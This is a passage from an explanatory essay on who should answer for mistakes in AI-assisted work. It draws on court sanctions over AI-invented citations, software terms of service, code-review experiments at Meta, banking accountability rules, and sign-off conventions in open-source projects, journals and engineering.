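The researchers regard an even split as the correct answer because the stories gave no reason to blame either teammate. But if an AI system can have tasks but no duties, as Porter and colleagues argue, it would be reasonable to hold people fully responsible. On that view, it is more surprising that participants still assigned the AI between 35 and 52 points.

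Earlier studies cited in the paper found that people readily blame algorithms after an error, or blame an AI more than a person for the same error. Those findings can be true alongside the results of the bank experiments. The earlier studies mostly looked at a machine acting separately from people, such as a chatbot that angered customers, whereas the bank experiments examined how people divide responsibility for a shared mistake. Someone might judge a chatbot's bad advice more harshly than a clerk's and still think that a clerk who works with the chatbot should answer for what they decide together. What people know about the cause probably matters too. The bank's auditors had not identified which teammate went wrong, but investigators of the Therac-25 had found a software error.

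### What the terms of service assign

Contracts assign responsibility before anything fails. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools. The providers generally give users the rights to the tool's output and make them responsible for whether it is correct and lawful. For instance, OpenAI's terms require users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, and GitHub's terms make users fully responsible for Copilot's suggestions.

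The terms of Replit, Cursor and JetBrains require users to cover the provider's losses from certain claims. Anthropic's consumer terms limit its total liability to the amount the user paid or $100, whichever is greater. OpenAI offers business customers some protection against claims over output, but not if they ignored or switched off the relevant safety features.

In 1996, Nissenbaum described ownership without liability. The arrangement for coding tools is slightly different, because their makers still own the tools but hand over both the output and the responsibility for it.

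That arrangement makes sense when a tool suggests one line at a time and the developer reads each suggestion before accepting it. Treude argues that it suits agents less well, because the terms treat anything an agent does as the user's own use of the product. The pharmacy engineer let her agent work for forty minutes without confirming any of its steps. Under terms like these, she or her company would have the same responsibility as if she had read every line as it appeared, though she knew far less about the code.

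Treude read the terms but did not study how courts apply them. The terms also leave much of the pharmacy case open. The patient never agreed to them, and the "user" may be the company, in which case they don't settle whether the engineer, the colleague or the manager should answer for the mistake within it. The people who are supposed to check the work may not know they have that duty, since developers often see the terms only when they create an account.

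### Two sets of filings with invented cases

In two American cases from 2025, several lawyers handled filings that contained AI-generated citations to non-existent court decisions, and each lawyer left the checking to someone else.

*Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute, came before the federal court for the Central District of California in 2025. A partner at one law firm used several AI tools to research an outline, then sent it to lawyers at a second firm, who incorporated it into a brief. He didn't tell them he had used AI, and they didn't ask. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

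In his sworn statement, the partner wrote that he had assumed someone had thoroughly checked the citations. A partner at the second firm assumed the final preparations would include a check. He also did not doubt the outline, because he had worked with its author for years and respected him. This fits Karau and Williams's finding that people loafed when they expected their co-workers to do well.

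Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle disputes over evidence, could not find two of the authorities cited in the brief and told the lawyers. They fixed those two and resubmitted the brief with about half a dozen other AI errors still in it. Wilner threw out the briefs supporting the client's request for documents and refused the request, although he accepted that she was not at fault. He also ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 and made them jointly liable, so the other side could collect the whole amount from either one. He did not penalise any individual lawyer, because he regarded the episode as a "collective debacle" and accepted the lawyers' apologies as sincere.

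In *Johnson v. Dunn*, the law firm Butler Snow defended the former head of Alabama's prison system against a prisoner's lawsuit. A partner asked ChatGPT for supporting cases and added them to two motions without looking them up, which broke the firm's rules. The lawyer who had drafted the motions corrected the grammar in the partner's additions, then signed and filed both motions. He did not usually check citations that came from his supervisors. The head of their practice group scanned one motion, approved it within about fifteen minutes and never read the other.

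In the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order* (2025), Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded three Butler Snow lawyers over motions that cited hallucinated cases, removed them from the lawsuit and referred them to the state bar. ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers* reports that they also had to give a copy of the order to every lawyer at the firm. Only the partner had known about the ChatGPT search, but the other two had made no effort to verify the motions that carried their names.

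Manasco cleared an associate named on one motion because he had received drafts by email but had not worked on them and supervised nobody. She also cleared a lawyer whose name the drafter had added by mistake. She cleared the firm partly because it had warned its lawyers about AI errors since 2023 and required written permission to use AI tools for research. After the failure, it had also paid another firm to check more than 2,400 of its citations, and the check found no more invented ones. Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025) reports that Manasco cited the firm's warnings as a reason why a fine and a reprimand would not be enough for the three lawyers.

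| | *Lacey v. State Farm* | *Johnson v. Dunn* |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer who used AI | No personal penalty | Reprimanded, removed from the case and referred to the bar |
| Lawyers who relied on a colleague | No personal penalty | Same penalties for the signer and the head of the group |
| Law firms | Two firms ordered to pay $31,100 | No penalty |
| Client | Lost the request for documents | Allowed to file corrected motions |

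The lawyers had behaved in much the same way, yet one judge penalised the firms and the other penalised individuals. Whether a firm had an AI policy does not fully explain the difference. The second firm in *Lacey* also restricted its lawyers' access to AI tools, and none of them had used any for the brief. It still had to pay, because its lawyers had not checked the citations and then resubmitted a faulty brief.

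Butler Snow escaped a penalty partly because of the type of motion at issue in *Johnson*. Under the main federal rule on improper filings, a firm normally shares responsibility for what its lawyers do. That rule does not cover this type of motion, so Manasco had to rely on the court's general powers, which required her to find bad faith or something close to it. She found it in the three lawyers' conduct but not in the firm's. With a different type of filing, the firm might have been penalized too.

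Neither judge had much trouble with the problem of many hands. Each lawyer sanctioned in *Johnson* had a duty to the court, and looking up the cases would have quickly shown that the filing was false. In Chockler and Halpern's terms, any one of them alone could have prevented the filing, so sharing the work did not reduce anyone's responsibility.

A later federal case in Delaware shows that a court can find someone responsible without punishing them. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules by filing a brief with invented authorities, but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two. The third, the local lawyer, explained that he had received the brief at the last minute, but still took responsibility for its errors. If the judge spared him for those reasons, his lack of time and his candour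 affected the penalty but did not remove the duty. The pharmacy colleague, who had ten minutes to read nine hundred lines, might be treated the same way.

### When the company answers

A customer may not need to know which person made the mistake. In 2025, Deloitte delivered a report to the Australian government on the country's system for penalising jobseekers who miss their obligations. The fee was about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of the fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of an OpenAI model and left the recommendations unchanged.

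The government had a contract with one company, Deloitte, and could get money back from it without working out who had generated the references or who should have checked them. Deloitte did not publicly identify those people, so outsiders could not judge whether the fault lay with a careless individual or with the firm's way of preparing reports. The refund also did nothing for jobseekers or anyone else who might have relied on the first version.

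The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive gives some injured people a claim against a company they have no contract with. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. A court can presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if the technology's complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. When several companies are liable for the same harm, the injured person can recover the full amount from any of them.

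A company cannot use a contract to limit this liability towards the injured person. A $100 cap in a coding tool's terms may restrict what the pharmacy can recover from the supplier, but it would not restrict a valid claim by the patient.

If the pharmacy were in the EU, the patient could argue that the nightly job was defective software. The directive treats a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer, so the pharmacy might be liable even though it never sold the program. A claim against the agent's supplier would be harder, because the patient would need to show that the agent itself was defective, and in the original case it had correctly carried out a bad instruction. Her claim would be stronger if the agent had chosen the matching rule, but courts have not yet settled how the directive applies to code that an agent writes.

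The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and some loss of data, but not purely financial losses. It also excludes mere information, so it would not help someone who lost money because of an invented citation in a report. Where the directive applies, a company must pay for the harm even if no employee deserves blame, so it has a reason to fix a dangerous process.

### Does blaming the last human prevent the next failure?

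Manasco defended severe personal sanctions as a deterrent. She argued that lawyers kept filing invented cases even though reprimands and modest fines had become common, and that a sanction should make it unprofitable to use AI this way. The argument is persuasive for false citations, since lawyers know they must check citations and can do so quickly. If courts accepted "I thought someone else had checked" as an excuse, everyone in a chain of reviewers could use it, much as Thompson's officials could all say that someone else would have done the same.

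There is little evidence, however, about how severe a sanction has to be to deter lawyers from filing invented citations. The number of invented citations could rise after small fines because more lawyers had started using AI, even if each of them had become more careful. Severe penalties have not ended the problem either. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) reported in June 2026 that a judge had removed lawyers after discovering that both sides had used AI, though one case doesn't prove that severe penalties fail. To measure deterrence, researchers would have to compare the number of false filings with the number of filings that lawyers prepared with AI.

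Harsh sanctions may also be unfair. In *Reasonable or Overreach?*, Artigliere and Hamilton (2025) use *Johnson v. Dunn* to ask whether such sanctions are justified when invented citations typically do little substantive harm. They want courts to distinguish reckless misconduct from honest mistakes. Butler Snow had made a related argument, pointing out that real cases supported the same legal points as the invented ones. Manasco dismissed this as luck and said that reducing penalties for it would tempt lawyers who felt sure of their conclusions to skip checking their citations. In *Lacey*, Wilner nearly included the invented material in a judicial order, so the harm is sometimes small only because someone else caught the error in time.

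Another objection is that punishing individuals can hide faults in how an organisation works. At Butler Snow, the practice group often copied citations from its earlier filings, apparently without rechecking them, and the drafter trusted whatever his supervisors added. Removing three lawyers from one case would not change those habits. The researchers who ran the bank experiments warn that workers paired with AI may take too much blame, and that their organisations may then learn the wrong lesson. They recommend giving staff a safe way to report near misses. Someone who expects to be punished for an agent's mistake has a reason to fix it quietly, which keeps others from finding out that the agent makes such mistakes.

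But an inquiry into individuals can also reveal these habits. Manasco made each of Butler Snow's lawyers explain what they had done, which showed how they worked, and the firm then promised to check every citation before filing. The danger is greater when people stop asking questions once someone has been named as responsible, as nearly happened after the Uber crash.

Whether blame is useful therefore depends on what the last person could realistically have done. One way to judge this is to imagine a different, careful person in the same position. Almost any lawyer who looked up the citations in *Johnson* would have found the problem, so holding the signer responsible gives the next signer a good reason to look them up. At the pharmacy, a careful reviewer with a free morning might have questioned the matching rule, but one with ten minutes and a clean report from an agent probably would not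 have. If the company dismissed the colleague and changed nothing else, his replacement would review the next nine-hundred-line change under the same conditions.

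## Does naming one responsible person help?

Before its next change to patient records, the pharmacy company could name one person to review the change. In the volunteer's dilemma, a task always gets done if everyone knows which member of the group will do it. Meta tested this idea on its programmers.

### A named reviewer at Meta

Engineers at Meta can send a code change to a person or a whole team for review. Sending it to a team is convenient when they have changed another group's code and don't know who there should review it. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, suspected that changes sent to a team were slow to get a review because each member expected someone else to do it.

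Meta already had a program that ranked likely reviewers for each change. In spring 2023, Rigby and colleagues randomly split 12,500 engineers into two equal groups. When an engineer in one group sent a change only to a team, the program assigned the review to one of its top three candidates, chosen at random. In the other group, such changes still went only to the team. Changes with a named reviewer spent 11.6% less time in review. That time includes waiting for a reviewer, but not the time the author spends reworking the change.

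The researchers had decided in advance to track time in review, which they hoped to improve, and a "guardrail" they didn't want to make worse, which was how long reviewers spent looking at each change. They needed the guardrail because a named person could clear the request quickly by approving it unread. Viewing time did not change significantly. One engineer worried that the named reviewers would neglect other work, so Rigby and colleagues also checked changes that already had an individual reviewer, and found no significant slowdown. Meta then extended the system to every change sent only to a team.

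Because the trial assigned the new system at random, differences between the engineers or their code are unlikely to explain the result. But Rigby and colleagues measured speed and did not count the defects that reviewers caught or missed. Viewing time is a poor substitute for that count, because students with a robot partner in the circuit-board experiment spent about as long on each board as students working alone but missed more defects.

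The system also chose the person it named from the program's best candidates, so a team that picked someone at random might gain less. The trial took place before coding agents were common, and slow responses may be a smaller part of the problem for a team with agents. The pharmacy's change, for example, got a reviewer quickly but needed a more careful one.

### The expert's queue

The person who knows the code best is the obvious one to name, but may already have too many reviews. Rigby and colleagues cite a study of open-source projects in which 20% of the reviewers did 80% of the reviews, and another in which reviewers with longer queues took longer to respond.

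A few months before the trial of named reviewers, they had tried to spread the work more evenly in a trial with 28,000 engineers. The program divided each candidate's score by

e^(0.1 × workload),

where workload was based on the time the candidate had spent reviewing in the past seven days. This moved busy experts down a list of five names and less busy candidates up it. The author of the change still made the choice.

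When the researchers simulated this on past reviews, the workload of the top-ranked reviewer fell by 73%, but in the trial it fell by only 18%. Authors picked the first name on the list for 20% of changes, down from 30%. Rigby and colleagues think authors skipped the first name when that person had time but too little experience with the code. Reviews did not get significantly faster.

The trial did not measure whether overloaded reviewers miss more defects, so it doesn't show how much harm comes from relying on the best ones. It does show that a company can't easily relieve them, because engineers keep going back to the people they trust. If the pharmacy has one engineer who understands patient records well and names him on every change that touches them, he will soon have only ten minutes for each. Choosing at random among three suitable people, as Meta did in the later trial, spreads the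 work and still makes clear who should review each change.

### A whole feature for one developer

A company can also make one person responsible for a result rather than for a review. Brightsquid, the Canadian health-care software company, began doing this in March 2020. Until then, a product manager split each user story (a short description of something a user needs) into tasks and assigned them. After the change, the manager gave each whole story to one developer, who designed the solution, defined the tasks, brought in colleagues and reported on progress.

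Koana, Chew and colleagues (2023), in *Ownership in the Hands of Accountability at Brightsquid*, compared four projects in the two years before the switch and the two years after it. They first calculated how much of the variation in bugs between files was explained by size, churn and complexity, and then how much more was explained when they added the number of minor contributors. They reported a gain of 18.8 percentage points before the switch and 4.5 after it, and concluded that the code had become less sensitive to who had worked on it.

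| | March 2018 to March 2020 | March 2020 to March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained by size, churn and complexity | 63.9% | 86.2% |
| Variation explained after adding minor contributors | 85.2% | 95.4% |
| Gain, by subtraction | 21.3 points | 9.2 points |
| Gain as a share of what was left to explain | 59% | 67% |
| Commits in the four projects | 2,146 | 680 |
| Bug fixes in the four projects | 1,248 | 267 |

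The gains that Koana and colleagues reported do not match their own averages, which imply a drop from about 21 points to 9. Even that drop may mean little, because after the switch the other three measures left at most 13.8 points of the variation for minor contributors to explain. Minor contributors explained about two thirds of that remainder, a slightly larger share than before the switch. Almost all of the drop also came from two of the four projects, one of which had only ten bug fixes in the later period.

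Other things changed at Brightsquid. The pandemic began in the same month as the new system, and the number of commits fell by two thirds. The company's managers said the team now tested less before a release and spent less time on requirements, so more problems surfaced afterwards. No comparable team kept the old system, so nobody can separate the new system's effect from that of the other changes. The managers believe that developers stopped acting as "order takers" and took more responsibility for the product. They may be right, but the bug data are weak evidence for it.

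Koana and colleagues also ran a wider survey, which 40 developers completed. Nearly all (94.7%) felt accountable for the quality of their assigned tasks, but more than half were neutral or negative about being accountable for customers' satisfaction. Assigning stories instead of tasks therefore gives many developers a duty they don't already feel.

### When does being accountable improve judgement?

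People who know they will have to answer for a decision may think harder about it, or they may put the effort into protecting themselves. Lerner and Tetlock's review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), found that accountability can reduce bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. It helps most when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to justify it, when they don't know what their audience thinks, and when the audience cares more about how they reached the decision than about the result. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

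The timing matters because someone who has already committed to a view has a reason to defend it. The audience's views matter because people who know what the audience thinks can simply agree. Otherwise they have to anticipate objections, and Tetlock found that people in this position examine the evidence more carefully and pay more attention to anything that doesn't fit. He calls this "preemptive self-criticism".

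Judging people by results has a different weakness, since a careful reviewer can be unlucky and a careless one can escape consequences for years. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments that favour judging the process, but warns that this research overlooks some things. One risk in software is that reviewers who expect their process to be inspected will learn to produce good paperwork.

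The pharmacy colleague met few of these conditions. He knew what his audience wanted, because the engineer was waiting for an approval and the agent had already reported no problems. He had no reason to expect that anyone would ask how he had checked the change unless it failed. The company could tell reviewers that each month it will pick a few merged changes, whether or not they caused trouble, and ask how the reviewer decided they were safe.

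### Accountability and automation bias

Several experiments have tested whether accountability makes people less likely to defer to a machine. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes the kind of task used in these experiments. Eighty students worked through simulated flights, tracking a target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do, and they knew it could be wrong. The aid gave no warning of six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average, although they knew the gauges were always right.

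In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a similar task but told some students they would have to justify their performance. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Those who were accountable only for something else, such as how fast they responded, did not improve in the same way. A company that names its reviewers but judges them by how quickly they clear their queues may therefore not see the same reduction in errors.

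The results for professionals are less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots they were accountable had no significant effect, but pilots who said they already felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and careful pilots may just be more likely to say they feel accountable. Still, the pattern may explain why the instruction made no significant difference, since many professionals already feel a sense of duty that an experimenter can't add much to.

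In a later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with help from an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less accurate aid made more errors, unless the experimenters had made them accountable. So accountability can counteract automation bias, but the best evidence comes from students doing unfamiliar tasks.

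### Owners on a list

Many technology companies call the one person who is accountable for a project or decision the "directly responsible individual", a term Apple made popular. That person may delegate all the work. Colleagues know from the title whom to ask, but the title doesn't define what the person must check or come with any power to check it.

Software teams can build a similar rule into the repository. On GitHub, a code-owner file lists the accounts or teams responsible for each part of the code. When a pull request changes that part, GitHub requests a review from the listed owners, and the software team can block the merge until an owner approves. One approval is enough even if the file lists several owners for the same code. Naming a team in the file therefore recreates the situation Meta's trial was meant to fix, in which everyone may wait for someone else.

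The list can also go out of date. Meta's original program ranked people largely by who had last edited the code, and it kept suggesting engineers who had moved to other projects. When Rigby and colleagues trained a better one, the time a candidate had spent looking at the author's earlier changes accounted for about a third of its predictive power, while having written changes to the same files accounted for less than 5%. These figures are about who is likely to do a review, not who would do it best, but they suggest that the listed owner is often not the person who reads the code.

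### Named managers in British banks

The largest attempt to make named people answer for complex organisations is in British finance. After the 2008 crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. It argued that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". Since 2016, banks have had to give their most senior managers written statements of responsibilities and map how these fit together. A regulator approves each manager. Managers can still delegate, but they must take reasonable steps to do it properly and control their part of the business.

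The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) reports that 94% of the senior managers it surveyed thought the industry's behaviour had improved. The authority urges caution about these answers because they came from firms it regulates. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, adds that the survey covered less than a tenth of the firms the authority regulates. In a separate survey of bank employees, 66% said in 2019 that they believed their senior leaders took responsibility, up from 58% in 2016, though the survey's coverage had widened between those years.

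Interviews suggest that managers' understanding and behaviour may have changed. The *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report*, by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the other regulator involved, drew on interviews with 45 people at 15 firms and other bodies. The FCA reported that senior managers had become clear about what accountability meant for them. Independent researchers writing for Oxford Law Blogs (2024) heard that managers made decisions more conscientiously and documented them better, but that some had become defensive, calling in lawyers and avoiding risks. This defensiveness is close to what one would expect from Lerner and Tetlock's review, since a manager who fears being judged in hindsight by a regulator has a reason to prepare a defence.

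The effect may also be mostly limited to senior managers. Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks* describes a trade association's survey of 60 senior managers, which found more caution among senior managers but less evidence of change among other staff. When the rules began, Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in* reported that some bankers were declining senior roles or playing down their own importance to avoid being named as responsible.

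In about four and a half years, firms reported only 16 cases to the Prudential Regulation Authority of disciplining a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules, out of roughly 7,850 senior posts. *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025) found that weak enforcement mattered little except for the signal it sends. If so, knowing exactly what they are accountable for may influence managers more than the threat of a penalty. But none of these studies compared similar banks with and without the regime, or measured whether decisions improved.

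In April 2026, the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* set out plans to halve the regime's administrative burden. Firms must certify every year that thousands of staff below the senior managers are fit for their jobs, and several firms said the certificate had become a formality. The government intends to remove that requirement from the law and let regulators design a lighter one, but it is keeping the named senior managers. Some respondents warned that cutting the number of senior roles too far would leave no one responsible for some risks and overload the remaining managers.

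### The EU's rule on human oversight

Article 26(2) of the European Union's AI Act applies a similar idea to AI. Organisations that use a high-risk AI system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them the support they need. Another article requires a design that lets those people disregard the system's output or stop the system, and that helps them stay aware of automation bias.

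These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. They now start in December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, so nobody knows yet how well they work. The Act doesn't require a single overseer, so an organisation could comply by appointing a group whose members all rely on one another. Writing software is not on the list of high-risk uses, so the pharmacy would probably not have to appoint anyone just because an agent wrote its code.

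### What a named person needs

Naming someone as responsible can make matters worse if that person has no real control, because everyone then knows in advance whom to blame. Ryan and colleagues call such a person a "liability sink", much like Elish's moral crumple zone. To prevent this, they recommend writing down each role's tasks and resources during development, then looking for duties that nobody has, that two people have, or that someone has without knowing it. At the pharmacy, this might have shown that nobody was responsible for checking whether a name and a birthday are enough to identify a patient.

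The person who gets that duty has to be able to carry it out. A good programmer could understand the matching rule and still not know how many patients share a name and a birthday, so the company might do better to name someone from the database team. That person would also need enough time, so the company has to consider how much reviewing they already do. Meta's program estimated that workload from the time each candidate had spent reviewing in the past week.

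A reviewer needs authority to act on a doubt. Someone who suspects the matching rule is wrong must be able to demand a test on real patient records, have the change split into smaller parts, or delay the release while the database team investigates. Without that authority, they can only approve the change or complain about it.

They also need to be able to refuse to approve a change, and to turn down a review they can't do properly. Meta's engineers, for example, can resign from a review if they don't feel qualified. The pharmacy colleague's power to withhold approval had little effect in the version where the manager overruled him by telephone. If she can overrule his refusal, the company should name her as the person responsible for the release, and him as responsible only for his advice.

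## What should a signature on AI-assisted work commit the signer to?

Even if the pharmacy company makes the manager responsible for a release and the colleague responsible only for his advice, both may record their decisions by clicking the same button. An investigator who found the two approvals in the log could not tell that they meant different things, so the company also has to decide what each person is signing for.

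A signer could certify that the work has a lawful origin, or that they have read, understood or tested it. They could also promise to answer for it later. Making one of these commitments does not imply making another. A reviewer can read all nine hundred lines of the pharmacy's change without understanding why the job matches patients by name and birthday. An engineer who understands the rule may never have run it on real patient records, which is the check most likely to have exposed the problem. The manager can promise to answer for the release without having read any code.

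Where the work came from, and whether the signer read, understood and tested it, are matters of fact, so someone may later show that the signer's statement was false. A promise to answer for the work is harder to check, because nobody learns whether the signer will keep it until something fails.

### The Linux kernel's sign-off

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs most web servers and all Android phones. Its contributors end each patch (a proposed change) with a "Signed-off-by" line that gives their name. The line refers to the Developer's Certificate of Origin, which the project adopted in 2004 after a company called SCO claimed to own some of the code in Linux.

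The certificate, reproduced in OfflineIMAP's *Developer's Certificate of Origin*, lets signers certify one of three things. The first is that they wrote at least part of the contribution and have the right to submit it under the file's open-source licence. The second is that the contribution builds on earlier work whose licence, to the best of their knowledge, allows them to submit it. The third is that they are passing on, unmodified, a contribution they received from someone who made the same certification.

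All three options concern lawful origin. Someone with the right to submit a piece of code could truthfully sign off on it without having read it. Kernel developers use separate lines for other claims. A person who adds "Reviewed-by" states that they have done a technical review and know of no problem that should keep the patch out, but does not guarantee that the code works. "Tested-by" means the named person has successfully run the patch in some environment.

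The Linux kernel's rules for AI attach more duties to the sign-off. Under *AI Coding Assistants*, an AI agent must not add a Signed-off-by line, because only humans can legally certify the origin of code. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, sign off in their own name and take full responsibility for it. *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* adds that contributors must understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. If they can't, the maintainers, who decide what goes into each part of the kernel, may reject the patch without detailed review.

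The project is less strict about testing. Under its guidelines, contributors should describe how they tested a change. When an AI assistant looks for bugs, it must try to demonstrate any serious bug it finds, check that its fix works, and state plainly what it could not build or test. It must leave the result for a person to review and never send anything itself.

A contributor who signs off on AI-generated code has thus accepted nearly all of the five commitments. But the sign-off line has not changed, and the certificate it refers to still covers only the code's origin. The other duties are in separate documents that some contributors have never read.

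### Projects that accept AI code and projects that refuse it

LLVM, a large project that makes tools for building compilers, adopted a policy on tool-assisted contributions after a rise in poor AI-assisted ones during 2025. *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* requires every contribution to have a human author who attests that it is worth the time it takes to review. Contributors may use any tool, but they must read and review all the output before asking anyone else to look at it. They are fully accountable for the contribution and should be able to answer questions about it during review. The policy advises newcomers to start with small changes they can fully understand.

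This lets reviewers test an author's understanding by asking a question and judging the answer. The test is weaker now that an author can pass the question to an agent and paste in its reply.

*AI-Assisted Contributions Policy* (Brooks, 2025) holds contributors to Fedora, a widely used version of Linux, accountable for everything they submit, whether or not they used AI. They vouch for its quality, licence compliance and utility. Fedora does not specify how they should check quality, so one contributor might read every line and another might only run the tests.

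Some projects refuse AI-generated code, often because of doubts about its origin. QEMU, which makes software that imitates computer hardware, announced in 2025 that it would decline such contributions because it was unclear how anyone could certify them under the Developer's Certificate of Origin. Language models learn from code under many licences, and users can't inspect the training data to check whether the output copies any of it. QEMU's policy is much stricter than LLVM's, but it allows exceptions, as Kant (2025) pointed out in *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024 over copyright, quality and ethical concerns. NetBSD, another operating system, requires prior written permission from its core developers for AI-generated code.

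In *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, Posch (2026) describes the kernel as an exception and writes that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted AI contributions, though she gives no count. Under a ban, contributors know exactly what they are promising. But maintainers can rarely prove that someone broke it, and it doesn't ensure that contributors understand code they wrote by hand or copied from a website.

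### Amazon's reported rule

A company can also ask someone more senior to sign AI-assisted work. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon would require its junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes, after a series of outages in its online shop.

Amazon disputed the report's account of the outages, saying that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool and none had involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

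If Amazon's account is right, a rule about AI-written code would not have covered the incident, because the AI influenced an engineer's decision, not the text of the change. A rule about "AI-assisted" changes would have covered it only if the engineer thought to mention the advice. The senior engineer's signature could certify any of the five things. If it certifies only that they looked at the change, the company has added a second checker, with all the problems of shared checking. The signature would mean more if they had to name a danger they looked for and explain how they ruled it out.

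### Authors, engineers and executives

Medical journals have tried to define what an author signs for. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many journals follow, has four criteria for authorship. An author must have contributed substantially to the research, helped to write or critically revise the article, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work. Being accountable means making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about the accuracy or integrity of any part.

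Chatbots cannot be authors because they cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality. Human authors must disclose how they used AI and be able to assert that the article contains no plagiarism, including in anything the AI produced.

The ICMJE does not expect each author to have checked everything. A statistician on a cancer trial may be unable to judge the pathology, but should know which co-author is responsible for it. In *When Authorship Fails* (1997), Rennie, Yank and Emanuel made the more radical proposal that journals replace authors with contributors, print what each person had done, and name one or more guarantors. A guarantor would have contributed substantially and made an extra effort to ensure the integrity of the whole project. This separates credit for a part from responsibility for the whole. Many journals now print lists of contributions, and some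 also require a guarantor.

For software, the equivalent would be a record in which the engineer signs for the instructions, the database specialist for the matching rule, and a guarantor for the release. If no one had signed for the matching rule, the guarantor would have a reason to ask who had checked it.

In the United States, a licensed professional engineer puts a seal on plans for structures such as bridges. The engineer may seal only work done under their "responsible charge", which generally means they directly controlled and personally supervised it. To meet the test for this in California's regulations, the engineer must be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions in enough detail to leave little doubt that they were competent to do the work and took part in it.

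This standard is more demanding than code review, because an engineer who only inspects finished plans has not controlled how they were made. In 2024, the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers considered a case in which an engineer used AI-assisted software to draft plans, gave them only a high-level review and sealed them. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board found that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge, though it did not object to the use of AI in itself. By that standard, the pharmacy colleague could not have sealed the nightly job even if he had read all of it. The engineer who wrote the instructions could have sealed it if she had supervised the agent's work more closely instead of letting it accept its own steps.

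Company executives sign for far more than they could read. Since 2002, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act has required the chief executive and chief financial officer of every company listed in the US to certify its annual and quarterly reports. They state that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no materially false statement and fairly presents the company's finances. They also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls, such as the rule that one person can't both order and approve a payment, and say they have evaluated whether the controls work. An executive who wilfully makes a false certification faces up to 20 years in prison.

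The words "to their knowledge" allow executives to argue that they didn't know about a fraud. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive to stand trial on charges under this law, argued that his subordinates had hidden a huge accounting fraud from him. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. A civil court later ordered him to pay shareholders almost $2.9 billion. The duty to evaluate the controls partly limits this defense, because staying ignorant doesn't excuse executives from that duty.

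| Rule | Lawful origin | Has read it | Understands it | Has tested it | Will answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux sign-off alone | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Linux kernel rules for AI-generated code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Should describe tests | Yes |
| LLVM | Yes | Yes | Should be able to answer questions | No | Yes |
| Fedora | Yes | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Yes |
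| ICMJE authorship | No plagiarism | Approves the final version | Own part, and knows who did the rest | No | Yes |
| Engineer's seal | No | Must have controlled the work | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sarbanes–Oxley certificate | No | Yes | Only "to their knowledge" | Has evaluated the controls | Yes |

Nearly all these rules make the signer responsible for the work, but few require the signer to test it. A software company could ask its reviewers to certify a narrower claim that others can check, such as "I ran this on a copy of last month's patient records and looked at fifty of the merged pairs".

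### Does signing change what people do?

For several years, the best-known evidence that signatures affect honesty was *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient*, published in 2012 by Shu, Mazar and colleagues. They claimed that people who signed an honesty statement at the top of a form, before filling it in, cheated less than people who signed at the bottom. In two laboratory experiments, participants reported their own earnings from a task. In a third study, car insurance customers who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 more miles on average than those who signed at the bottom. Government agencies and companies tried the idea.

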